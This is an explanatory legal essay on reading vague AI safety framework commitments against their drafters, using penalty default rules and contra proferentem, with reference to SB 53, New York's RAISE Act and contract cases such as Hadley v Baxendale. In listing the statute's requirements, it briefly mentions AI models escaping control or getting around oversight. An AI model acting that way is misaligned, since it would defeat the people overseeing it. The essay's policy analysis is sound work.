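# Reading Vague AI Safety Commitments Against the Developers That Wrote Them: Penalty Default Rules and Contra Proferentem

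## Safety frameworks and the laws that make them binding

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Developers first published these frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that violates its framework can now face a penalty. Because developers draft their own frameworks, this gives them a reason to choose loose wording.

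Two ideas from contract law could weaken that reason. Contra proferentem is the rule that courts read unclear wording against the party that wrote it. A penalty default applies when a document leaves a matter out. The law supplies a term the silent party dislikes, so that it will write its own next time. Whether either idea could work on a safety framework depends on what these frameworks contain and how the statutes treat them.

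### What a framework contains

A framework usually starts with a list of risk categories, the kinds of disaster the developer thinks its models could contribute to. Common entries are help with biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. For each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the danger becomes serious. In biology, the threshold might be that a model can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through the production of a known pathogen. Staff test new models against the thresholds. When a model crosses one, the framework commits the developer to safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection for the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would have to copy to steal the model. The framework also specifies who reviews the test results and who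 can approve or stop a release.

Here is an invented but typical promise that combines these pieces: "If a model reaches our biological threshold, we will not release it until our safety committee has confirmed that it has sufficient safeguards."

Safety frameworks were industry practice well before any legislature required them. Twenty AI companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told California legislators that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches.

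### What SB 53 requires

The act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The text of the act, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the company must comply with its framework as well as publish it, each promise in the framework becomes a legal duty whose content the company has chosen.

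The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
- setting and assessing capability thresholds
- applying mitigations when a model may pose a catastrophic risk
- reviewing those mitigations before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
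- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

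A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may make material changes without any authority's approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments under the framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements.

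Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Developers may make redactions necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

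A large developer that violates any of these duties, including a promise in its own framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act does not define a single violation, so a company that releases a model after skipping five promised tests may have committed one violation or five. The $1 million cap is 0.2 percent of the smallest annual revenue that brings a company under these duties.

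Enforcement also requires someone to notice the breach. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the act contains no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### No minimum for the promises

SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the quality of the promises to the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for legislators shortly before passage, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures." A framework that omitted cybersecurity would therefore not comply, but one that promised "appropriate" cybersecurity measures probably would. This is in tension with the act's own findings,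 in which the legislature criticizes developers' voluntary reporting as neither consistent nor sufficient and calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective."

SB 53's history partly explains this. An earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and set up a state board to issue guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the starting point for SB 53. Legislators then narrowed SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and simplified the disclosures. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked the bill's author for changing the level of detail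 required in the framework, though they still wanted further amendments.

Legislators also struck out the Attorney General's power to issue regulations. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that this power concerned the definitions that decide which developers the act covers. It would not have let the Attorney General say what a framework must promise. The final act moved the question of coverage to the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations to the legislature. The Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations, but only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. SB 53 therefore gives no California agency the power to set a minimum for frameworks or to supply a term that a framework omits.

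There is a serious case for leaving the content of safety frameworks to developers. They hold much of the technical knowledge, and the technology moves fast enough that a detailed statutory test could be obsolete within a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for that reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and equips public bodies to check what the companies claim. Public bodies can do this only if the claims are definite enough to check. As of November 2026, the Carnegie report still listed how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

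New York has gone a little further. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and replaced with an amended version in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of it copies SB 53, but under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main difference is that an office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this power has no real counterpart in California. The office could perhaps spell out what "in detail" means. On November 17, the state's Attorney General announced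 a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a Code of Practice, now in its final version, turns those duties into specific measures. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but CSIS describes a text that commits signatories to measures they did not each write for themselves. These include outside evaluation of models, except where a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find adequate experts. The vagueness of a company's own document matters less when the company has also committed to a common text.

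### Four ways to be unclear

The usual complaint about safety frameworks is that they are vague, and "vague" can refer to several different defects. These need to be distinguished because a rule that fixes one may have no effect on another. The sample sentences below are invented.

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. An example is the promise "We will complete a full risk assessment before deploying a new model." Deploying a model can mean releasing it to customers or putting it to use anywhere, including inside the company. If engineers used the model in-house for two months before anyone assessed it, the company kept its promise under the first meaning but broke it under the second. SB 53 defines "deploy" (roughly, as making a model available to a third party), but that definition governs the statute, and a company may use the word differently in its own document.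 A court that faces an ambiguity has only a few meanings to choose from and can pick the one that is stricter for the developer.

A vague term doesn't give a court a list of distinct meanings to choose from. Suppose a company promises, "We will release a model above our biological threshold only with sufficient safeguards." The meaning of "sufficient" is familiar, but the promise doesn't specify how much protection is enough. A model with no safeguards clearly falls short, and one that refuses every dangerous request in every test is presumably fine, but it is unclear whether a filter that stops 95 attempts in 100 is sufficient. To decide, a court would have to set a technical threshold that the drafter left out, then penalize the company for missing it. Companies recognize this problem in wording they didn't write. The same business groups complained that SB 53's test for protected whistleblowing,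 a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, was inherently subjective, and asked for a bright line.

A gap is a matter that the document doesn't cover. Suppose the only relevant sentence in a framework is "If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, we will delay its release." That is clear enough for an unreleased model. But a year later, a better test may show that a model already released had crossed the threshold all along. No reading of the sentence, however strict, determines whether the company must withdraw the model, restrict it or tell anyone, so a default rule has to supply the missing term.

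A discretion clause leaves the decision to the company that drafted it, as in "We will add safeguards where we determine that the risk warrants them." Lawyers might call this sentence perfectly clear, because it settles who decides. The company could break the promise by never making a determination, or perhaps by making one in bad faith, but it keeps the promise if it considers the matter and decides against more safeguards. Reading the clause strictly gains little, since even the most demanding reasonable reading leaves the decision with the company.

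In practice, a single commitment can combine these types. The promise about the safety committee, quoted earlier, puts a vague standard ("sufficient safeguards") inside a discretion clause (the committee must have "confirmed" it), so a challenger who won the argument over what the standard means could still lose over who applies it. OpenAI and its critics have already argued publicly about what the wording of OpenAI's framework requires.

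### Why the unclear promise is cheaper

A developer that must describe how it uses outside testers might write, "Two independent laboratories will test every new model for at least four weeks before release." Another might write, "We will seek external input where appropriate." Both statements address the topic, and SB 53 very likely treats them alike on the day of publication. Some months later, each developer releases a model after two laboratories have tested it for three weeks. The testing provides the same safety benefit in both cases, but the first developer has violated its framework and can face a suit from the Attorney General, while the second has arguably done more than it promised.

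The careful drafter's disadvantages continue when testing plans change. If it decides that three weeks is enough, it has to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, while its competitor can shorten or drop the testing without changing its framework. If the careful drafter falsely states that it followed its framework, a journalist can disprove the statement by checking the dates. The competitor's equivalent statement is almost impossible to disprove, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects it further. The whistleblower provisions also favor the competitor. They protect an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act, and an employee can hardly have reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to seek input "where appropriate."

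Customers, governments and a company's own engineers may still prefer a definite promise. A $1 million cap on penalties is unlikely to deter a company with billions in revenue from making one, though the risk of a public finding that it broke its safety commitments might. The committee's analysis reproduces Anthropic's argument that without SB 53, competition would push laboratories to scale back their safety and disclosure programs. The act stops large developers from publishing nothing, but it does much less to stop them from publishing less each year, in weaker language. The advantages of a clear promise mostly existed before 2026, when a company that broke one faced some embarrassment. SB 53 added legal penalties, which apply to promises clear enough for a company to be found in breach of them.

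## How a penalty default makes the better-informed party speak

When a developer leaves a matter out of its framework, SB 53 puts no term in its place, so the developer loses nothing by the omission. Contract law has dealt with missing terms for much longer. No contract covers every event, and when the parties disagree about something the contract leaves out, a court still has to decide who wins. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the field's general theories, that even refusing to enforce incomplete contracts would be a rule for deciding. Leaving a matter out therefore always has some legal consequence, and lawmakers can choose what it is.

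### Default rules and immutable rules

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term "penalty default" in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They distinguished default rules, which parties can replace with their own terms, from immutable rules, which apply whatever the contract says. If a contract for the sale of goods omits the price, American law supplies a reasonable price, but the parties can agree on any other price. The duty to perform a contract in good faith is immutable, as is a large developer's duty under SB 53 to publish a framework.

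The usual advice to lawmakers is to pick the default that most parties would have wanted. Craswell gives two economic reasons for this. First, nobody will pay to write a clause about a very unlikely event, so the default will govern and should be a good one. Second, when a clause is worth paying for, a default that already matches what the parties want saves them the cost of writing it.

Parties may leave a term out of a contract to save effort. Ayres and Gertner saw that a party may also keep quiet because it knows something the other side doesn't, and profits from that. A default that suits the informed party rewards its silence. They proposed that lawmakers sometimes choose a default the informed party dislikes, so that it has to raise the subject to get rid of the term. The "penalty" is the unwelcome term, not a fine.

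Sometimes the better-informed party knows more about the law itself. Suppose a house sale collapses and the buyer forfeits a deposit. The broker handles such contracts every week and knows who gets the money when the contract doesn't specify, while the homeowner probably doesn't. If the default gives the whole deposit to the homeowner, a broker who wants a share has to ask for it in writing, and the homeowner learns that the split is negotiable.

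### Hadley v Baxendale in numbers

Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. The crankshaft of a steam-powered mill broke, and the miller hired a carrier to take it to a manufacturer, who needed it as the model for a new one. The carrier was late, and the mill stood idle for five days. The miller sued for the lost profits, but the court refused them. It held that a party in breach must pay only for losses that follow in the usual course of things or that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. Most millers would have had a spare shaft, so the carrier had no particular reason to expect that a late delivery would stop the mill.

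An invented example shows why an economist might like this result. A carrier serves 100 shippers. A late delivery would cost 90 of them $100 each and the other ten $2,000 each, but the carrier can't tell which are which. With ordinary handling, which costs $20 a parcel, one parcel in ten arrives late. Careful handling costs $50 more per parcel and reduces late deliveries to one in 100. Because carriers compete, the price just covers the carrier's costs, including the compensation it expects to pay. Adding a special clause to the contract costs the shipper $25.

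For a parcel with $100 at stake, careful handling prevents only $9 of loss on average, which is less than it costs. For a parcel with $2,000 at stake, it prevents an average of $180, well above its cost. Ideally, only the ten large-loss shippers out of the 100 would get careful handling.

Suppose first that the default is full liability, so that the carrier pays whatever a shipper loses. The average loss from a late parcel is $290, and the carrier charges everyone $49, made up of $20 for handling and $29 for expected compensation. It gives every parcel ordinary handling, because careful handling costs $50 more and would save only about $26 a parcel in compensation. A large-loss shipper therefore gets full cover for $49. If it revealed its potential loss, the carrier would charge $90, made up of $70 for careful handling and $20 for the remaining risk, and the $25 cost of adding a clause to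 the contract would bring the total to $115. The large-loss shipper therefore has good reason to keep quiet. Small-loss shippers each pay $19 extra to subsidize it, but a clause to avoid the subsidy would cost them $25.

Now suppose the carrier owes no more than $100 unless the contract provides otherwise. The standard price falls to $30. A large-loss shipper that keeps quiet pays $30 and bears, on average, another $190 in uncompensated losses. Speaking up still costs $115, so it is now much cheaper than keeping quiet.

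| Average cost per parcel to the shipper | Full liability | Liability limited to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-loss shipper, silent | $49 | $30 |
| Large-loss shipper, silent | $49 | $220 |
| Large-loss shipper, asks for careful handling and full cover | $115 | $115 |

Under limited liability the carrier learns which ten parcels need care, and 90 shippers don't need to write a clause. The combined cost of handling, clauses and late deliveries falls from $4,900 to $3,850. Economists call this outcome "separation", because a shipper's choice of contract reveals its type. They call the outcome under full liability "pooling", because both types of shipper take the same contract at the same price.

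### The zero-quantity rule

Another of Ayres and Gertner's examples comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law. Courts will supply a reasonable price when a contract omits one, but they will not enforce a sale beyond the quantity the parties put in writing. If they wrote none, the default is in effect zero.

Hardly any buyer and seller would want a quantity of zero, because it leaves them with no deal. The uninformed party here is the court, since neither the buyer nor the seller is hiding anything from the other. They can write "500 barrels" in a few seconds, while a judge who has to reconstruct the number two years later needs witnesses and old correspondence, and taxpayers fund much of that work. A missing price is easier to reconstruct because the judge can look at the market, but the market doesn't show how many barrels this buyer needed.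 The harsh default stops the parties from leaving the quantity for the courts to work out at greater expense.

### What has to be true for it to work

A penalty default works only if one party has information that someone else, such as a carrier, a homeowner or a court, lacks. The informed party must also be able to write its own term cheaply. In the shipping example, if a clause had cost more than $130 to write, even the large-loss shippers would have stayed silent and gone on bearing the $190.

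A penalty default has to disadvantage the better-informed party, and that party has to know the rule exists. Full liability suited the shippers with large losses, so the carrier learned nothing. A miller who wrongly assumes that the carrier covers all losses will suffer the penalty and reveal nothing until the lawsuit. Craswell adds that parties may forget to write their own term, which leaves them with one that the lawmaker never meant them to keep.

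### Reasons to stay silent anyway

In the example, the shipper gained by speaking up partly because competition kept the carrier's price at its costs. Johnston's *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) examines what happens when the two sides haggle. A shipper who wants a low price tries to look as if it has little at stake. If there is only one carrier in town, a shipper who mentions $2,000 in lost profits also reveals how badly it needs the service. If the carrier then demands $300, the shipper would have done better to stay silent and accept the $220 cost. The carrier may also avoid the subject, because offering extra cover invites questions about how often it is late.

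Johnston also reviewed hundreds of cases on this kind of damages from the previous 120 years and found few in which the injured party claimed to have warned the other side of unusually large losses. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a shipper that gave the warning and got its clause would have had little reason to sue and would rarely appear in court records. Johnston described the survey as informal and did not treat it as conclusive.

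High-risk shippers may have reason to stay silent even when carriers compete. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, noticed that the standard model treats the loss from a breach as certain. In reality, a high-risk shipper may be more likely to suffer a loss of any kind, including the ordinary losses the carrier covers by default. Once it identifies itself, the carrier will charge more for that ordinary cover too.

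Different numbers show the effect. Ordinary handling still costs $20 and still makes one parcel in ten late, but careful handling now costs only $6 more, and a clause costs $1. When a parcel is late, an ordinary shipper loses $100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a risky shipper always loses $150. The default again limits compensation to $100. With 90 ordinary and ten risky shippers in the pool, the carrier expects to pay out $1.90 a parcel and charges $21.90. A silent risky shipper pays that and bears an average of $5 in uncompensated losses, for a total of $26.90. If it speaks, it gets careful handling and full cover for $27.50 plus $1 for the clause, a total of $28.50. It therefore stays silent, even though careful handling would save $7.50 a parcel overall. Cheaper drafting would not change its decision, because most of what it would lose by speaking is the subsidy from the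 ordinary shippers.

Ayres and Gertner replied in the same journal, as did Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, who had built their own model of *Hadley*. Adler reports in *Hadley reprise* that both pairs accepted that such silence can occur but denied that it is inevitable or necessarily common. Adler agreed with them on this but still disagreed about how often penalty defaults work, holding that they are efficient in a narrower set of circumstances than scholars had thought.

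*Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis 2005) used marketing data on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a slice of pound cake and an ergonomic pen to simulate the effects of different default rules in three small markets. Limited liability did better than full liability in all three. The result reverses if high-value buyers are much more likely to suffer the larger losses, which is close to Adler's point, if they face much higher costs in writing their own terms, or if most of the gains from better information go to low-value buyers. The model assumes perfect competition, so it does not address Johnston's argument. Only the buyers' valuations came from data, and failure to deliver these goods is unlikely to cause large losses like those from the stopped mill in *Hadley*. The study is better evidence that economists can test the theory than that the theory holds for large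 commercial contracts.

### Do penalty defaults exist?

Eric Posner, a law professor, doubted that the economic analysis of contracts could guide lawmakers at all. According to Geis, Posner argued in 2003 that nobody could collect the data needed to test the *Hadley* model or add up its many variables. Posner also faulted economists for failing to explain current law. Ayres called that a straw man because modern scholars were not trying to use efficiency to predict the details of current doctrine.

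The dispute sharpened at a symposium three years later. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, Posner (2006) denied that such rules exist. Ayres (2006) replied in *Ya-Huh* that they do exist and that they should.

The descriptive half of this quarrel is hard to settle even for *Hadley* itself. American courts now ask only whether the party in breach had reason to foresee the loss. Johnston notes that this test is much more generous than the strict limit in the economists' model, and that a shipper can often meet it without negotiating a special clause. Most shippers and carriers may also prefer limited liability, which would make the rule an ordinary majoritarian default. The zero-quantity rule is doubtful too, because a court may refuse to enforce the contract simply because it can't sensibly guess the quantity. A better candidate for a penalty default is a rule from agency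 law, which Adler quotes from a textbook. Someone who does business through an agent while staying hidden is liable on the contract. According to the textbook, this forces the hidden party to come forward and disclaim liability openly.

For safety frameworks, whether contract law already contains penalty defaults matters mostly in court. A judge asked to impose one would look for earlier cases that had done so, and Posner's denial that such rules exist would help the developer. A legislature could adopt a penalty default without precedent.

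It would still need a reason to think the rule worthwhile. At the same symposium, the economist Eric Maskin set aside the descriptive question and asked whether penalty defaults have a theoretical rationale. Ayres read Maskin's *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* (2006) as claiming that they are not efficient. The shipping example gives one reason for doubt. If a clause cost $10 instead of $25, the small-loss shippers would opt out of full liability to save their $19, and the carrier could infer that the rest had a lot at stake. Both defaults would then separate the two groups. Limited liability would have only the smaller advantage of requiring ten shippers, rather than 90, to write a clause.

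A default can also be harsher than it needs to be, so a lawmaker who wants disclosure should not assume that the harshest term will produce the best result. Oren Bar-Gill, another contributor to the Florida State University Law Review symposium, calculated the best limit on damages for a market with many types of buyer and perfect competition. He found that when buyers and sellers can communicate easily, the best limit is significantly higher than the average buyer's loss.

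### An AI developer as the informed party

One example is the promise to release a model above a biological threshold only with "sufficient safeguards". The developer's staff have a fair idea of what this means in practice, because they have seen the test results and may have an internal rule that a filter must stop 95 dangerous requests in 100. The Attorney General and the public have only the word "sufficient". A judge would see the missing figure as like the number of barrels in the sales contract, because the drafter could have added it in seconds.

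The developer doesn't always know either, since it may be writing about a model that it won't train for another year. A penalty default can't make it disclose what nobody knows, but might still lead it to state a procedure, such as who will set the figure and by what date.

Writing "95" is easy, but being held to it may carry legal risk. A penalty default would have to be unpleasant enough to outweigh that risk before a developer would make a clear promise. A default quantity of zero hurts a buyer and seller because both want a sale, but the current default for a developer is a safety obligation of zero, which suits it very well.

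Someone would have to replace it with a term that developers want to avoid. For example, if a framework gives no figure, the default might require a filter that stops 99 requests in 100. Bradley Karkkainen, also in the Florida State symposium, recommends defaults of this general kind for environmental regulation. Large developers have lawyers who would read such a rule as soon as it appeared, so ignorance of the law should not be a serious obstacle if the rule comes before the drafting. A rule that a court first announced in a suit over an old framework could not have influenced what the developer wrote. Developers might also simply accept the penalty. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, argues that drafters have little incentive to escape a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and that customers ultimately pay for.

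Johnston's problem of strategic silence also applies here. Suppose one developer requires its safeguards to stop 95 requests in 100 and a rival requires only 70, but both write "sufficient" in their frameworks. If the fallback were 99, the developer with the higher standard may well publish its figure. The rival would give journalists and customers evidence against itself by publishing 70, so it might prefer to say nothing, accept the fallback on paper and hope that nobody checks. Adler observes that a party likely to injure others would not freely confess it. Silence is less of a failure here than it was for the carrier, since the less careful developer would at least owe the stricter safeguard. But that obligation helps only if the state can detect a breach, which is already a weak point of SB 53.

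A larger difference from *Hadley* is that the miller needed the carrier's agreement to a new term and had to pay for it, whereas a developer writes its framework alone. The developer could escape a fallback of 99 by writing "our filters will stop at least half of dangerous requests". The penalty default would then have worked as intended, because everyone would know the developer's standard, but nobody would be safer unless customers took their business elsewhere or legislators set a minimum in response. Craswell makes a related point about mass sellers, who may gain nothing from learning about each buyer because they can't adjust their products or prices individually.

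It is also unclear how much a developer would have to write to escape the default. A default rule fills gaps, and a framework that promises "sufficient safeguards" has arguably left no gap. *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012) argues that scholars have spent decades on which defaults to choose and far too little time on how the law should let parties replace them. For safety frameworks, the second question may matter more. If any sentence on a subject displaces the default, developers will write a vague sentence on every subject and never face the penalty. A lawmaker could prevent this by treating a promise that contains no figure or test as silence. The default would then have to be definite too, since replacing "sufficient safeguards" with "reasonable safeguards" would give a court nothing clearer to apply. The alternative is a rule that applies to the unclear words themselves, such as contra proferentem.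 Boardman considers it an excellent candidate for a penalty default as a matter of description, but a poor one as a matter of policy.

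## How courts read unclear wording against its author

Contra proferentem is Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Medieval scholars of Roman law first formulated the rule, and American courts now use it mostly on insurance policies. But Leib and Thel (2015), in *Contra Proferentem and the Role of the Jury in Contract Interpretation*, also found courts applying it to employment contracts, leases, stock certificates, a marriage settlement and a letter from one lawyer to another. These documents set out rights between particular parties, whereas a developer publishes its safety framework to the world. Whether a court could apply the rule to such a framework depends partly on how the rule works in contract cases and why courts have it.

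### The steps before authorship matters

Suppose the earlier promise of a full risk assessment "before deploying a new model" appears in a developer's contract with a customer. The customer sues over a model that engineers used in-house before anyone had assessed it, and the developer replies that "deploying" means only releasing a model to customers.

The court first decides whether both readings are reasonable. A disagreement between the parties does not by itself make wording ambiguous. If "deploying" could reasonably mean only a release to customers, the company wins, and the court does not need to consider who wrote the sentence.

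Text, context and purpose help the court decide which readings are reasonable and, if several are, which one is best. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* includes the standard American statement of these tools, which comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Courts give ordinary words their ordinary meaning and technical words their technical meaning, and they read the document as a whole. If another clause mentions models "deployed internally", that supports the customer's reading. Courts also give great weight to the parties' main purpose when they can find it. If the promise was meant to catch dangers before anyone relies on a model, that purpose also supports the customer's reading.

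The company's past conduct is stronger evidence against it than for it. If the company assessed its last three models before any in-house use, the customer can cite this as evidence that the company knew what it had promised. Having used all three in-house before assessing them would help the company much less, because the Restatement's commentary gives no weight to one party's self-serving conduct.

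Trade custom can make even a numerical term less strict. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contract calls for horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein". Both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 percent as 50, so 49.5 percent satisfies the contract. A developer that promised a filter stopping 95 dangerous requests in 100 might make a similar argument about measurement error.

The court also asks what each side knew. If the company had reason to know that the customer took "deploying" to include in-house use, and the customer had no reason to suspect a narrower meaning, the customer's meaning prevails. The customer wins here because of what the parties understood, so the court has not yet applied contra proferentem. It considers who wrote the wording only if two reasonable readings remain after these steps and it cannot tell which one the parties shared.

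### The rule in four legal texts

Under section 206 of the Restatement, which Trans-Lex reproduces, courts choosing among "the reasonable meanings" of a term generally prefer the one "which operates against the party who supplies the words". California's version, section 1654 of the Civil Code, applies when the other rules of interpretation have not removed an uncertainty. Courts then read the language "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". The party that supplied the words usually also caused the uncertainty, but a developer that copied an unclear phrase from SB 53 into a contract could fairly blame the legislature for the uncertainty.

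The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules that parties and arbitrators may adopt for international business contracts. Article 4.6 sets a preference for reading "unclear" terms against the party that supplied them. Its wording is broader than section 206's, since a term can be unclear without having two distinct meanings. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* lists awards from the International Chamber of Commerce, the Iran-US Claims Tribunal and maritime arbitrators in New York, so the rule is familiar well outside consumer disputes.

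Article 5 of the European Union's Unfair Terms Directive requires businesses to write their consumer terms in plain, intelligible language. If a term's meaning is in doubt, the reading most favorable to the consumer prevails. Unlike California's rule, this one doesn't require other rules to fail first. It also doesn't apply when a consumer group or public body asks a court to ban a term outright, because a consumer-friendly reading could make an unfair term look fair and so protect the business that wrote it. The directive is a poor template for a safety framework because it protects consumers, and the people harmed by an AI model's misuse may never have been the developer's customers.

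### Tie-breaker or first resort

In most contract disputes, courts use contra proferentem as a tie-breaker. Under *Klapp v. United Insurance Group Agency*, a 2003 Michigan Supreme Court decision, jurors should favor the non-drafter only if they can't determine what the parties intended after considering all the relevant evidence. California's model jury instruction takes the same approach. *Construction Against The Draftsman* likewise limits the rule in New York to cases in which every other aid to interpretation has failed.

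By June 2014, 44 states had adopted special rules for reading insurance contracts, to balance the parties' unequal bargaining power, according to *An Analysis of Interpretation of Insurance Contracts* (Henry, 2017). Under the strict version of contra proferentem, a court reads wording against its author as soon as it finds the wording ambiguous. A Texas appeals court took this about as far as possible in *Adrian Associates v. National Surety* (1982), which Boardman examines in detail. The policy excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground", and the water had come from an underground main. The insurer said the exclusion covered all such water, but the court decided that it might cover only natural water. It held that a court must adopt the policyholder's reading of an exclusion if that reading is not unreasonable, even when the insurer's is more reasonable.

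The choice of version can decide a case. Suppose a judge thinks the developer's narrow reading of "deploying" is better but accepts that the wider reading is reasonable. The developer wins under the tie-breaker version, because there is no tie, but loses under the Texas version. A federal court in New Jersey went further in a 1993 dispute over the word "sudden", holding that the rule barred it from considering even conclusive proof of what the drafter intended.

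The rule has limits even in insurance. Judge Richard Posner wrote that "You wrote it, you lose" is not the law. The policyholder must still offer a reasonable reading of the policy.

A drafter can sometimes benefit from the tie-breaker version of the rule. *Flipping the Script* (Horton 2009) describes class actions over nearly half a million Ford trucks. Ford's sales documents had promised an "upgraded radiator". Buyers said this meant a 1.42-inch radiator and that they had received the standard 1.02-inch one. Ford did not dispute their interpretation. Leib and Thel infer more broadly from Horton's work that if a jury must hear evidence of what the parties meant before it can apply the rule, buyers may be unable to sue as a class over an ambiguous contract. Each buyer would have to sue alone, and few people would do so over a radiator.

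It also matters whether a judge or a jury applies the rule. States differ on this, and many have never addressed the question. A judge's ruling on a point of law can guide later cases, but a jury's finding about one document sets no precedent. The rule is meant to teach drafters to write clearly, and it does so much less effectively if each verdict affects only the parties to the case.

A developer writes every word of its framework, as an insurer does with a policy. In *Klapp*, Justice Elizabeth Weaver argued in a separate opinion that courts should apply contra proferentem as the primary rule when one party has drafted the whole contract without negotiation. Her colleagues did not adopt that view. Under California's statute, courts turn to the rule only after other rules of interpretation, although they apply it more strongly to take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

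### Why the author should lose

The oldest justification for reading unclear wording against its author is that the author is at fault for it. The party that chose the words probably looked after its own interests, had more reason to notice the uncertainty, and may have left the meaning unclear on purpose. This reasoning fits a developer whose lawyers choose "deploying" over "releasing" and later insist that the two mean the same thing.

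Unequal bargaining power is another justification. Arthur Corbin, who wrote a leading contracts treatise, called contra proferentem "chiefly a rule of policy" that generally favors the underdog. A person buying home insurance can't edit the policy, so courts read its unclear terms in the buyer's favor. California's Attorney General is not an underdog, but the people a framework is supposed to protect had no say in its wording.

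A third justification is based only on cost. Clear drafting costs less than a lawsuit, so the law should put the burden of ambiguity on whoever could have avoided it most easily. In one case, Beau Heimer, 22, drank with friends and then crashed a dirt bike in a farm field at night, with a blood alcohol level nearly twice the legal limit for driving. The health insurer relied on an exclusion for the "illegal use of alcohol". Heimer was old enough to drink legally but too drunk to drive legally, and the exclusion didn't make clear which kind of illegality mattered. The insurer could easily have added "including driving while intoxicated". The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Heimer. According to *Contract Law — Canons of Interpretation* (2018), a Harvard Law Review comment, the court used contra proferentem to move the burden of ambiguity from itself to the party that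 could avoid it most easily.

This is the best of the three arguments for reading a framework strictly, because it doesn't require the developer to have a bad motive or the other party to be weak. But it applies only to questions the developer could have foreseen, because those are the ones it could most easily have clarified. If a new kind of model makes an old phrase ambiguous, a court can't assume that a few more words in the original document would have resolved the ambiguity.

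Horton and Boardman both base their explanations on certainty. They argue that drafters of mass-produced contracts need a clause to have one predictable meaning, and may care less about which meaning it is. An experiment by Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman suggests a different explanation. Participants felt less bound by obligations that the other side had dictated, which might be why the law gives people more freedom in reading such obligations. That explanation doesn't apply to a safety framework, because the developer bound by the promise also wrote it.

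### *Lamps Plus v. Varela*

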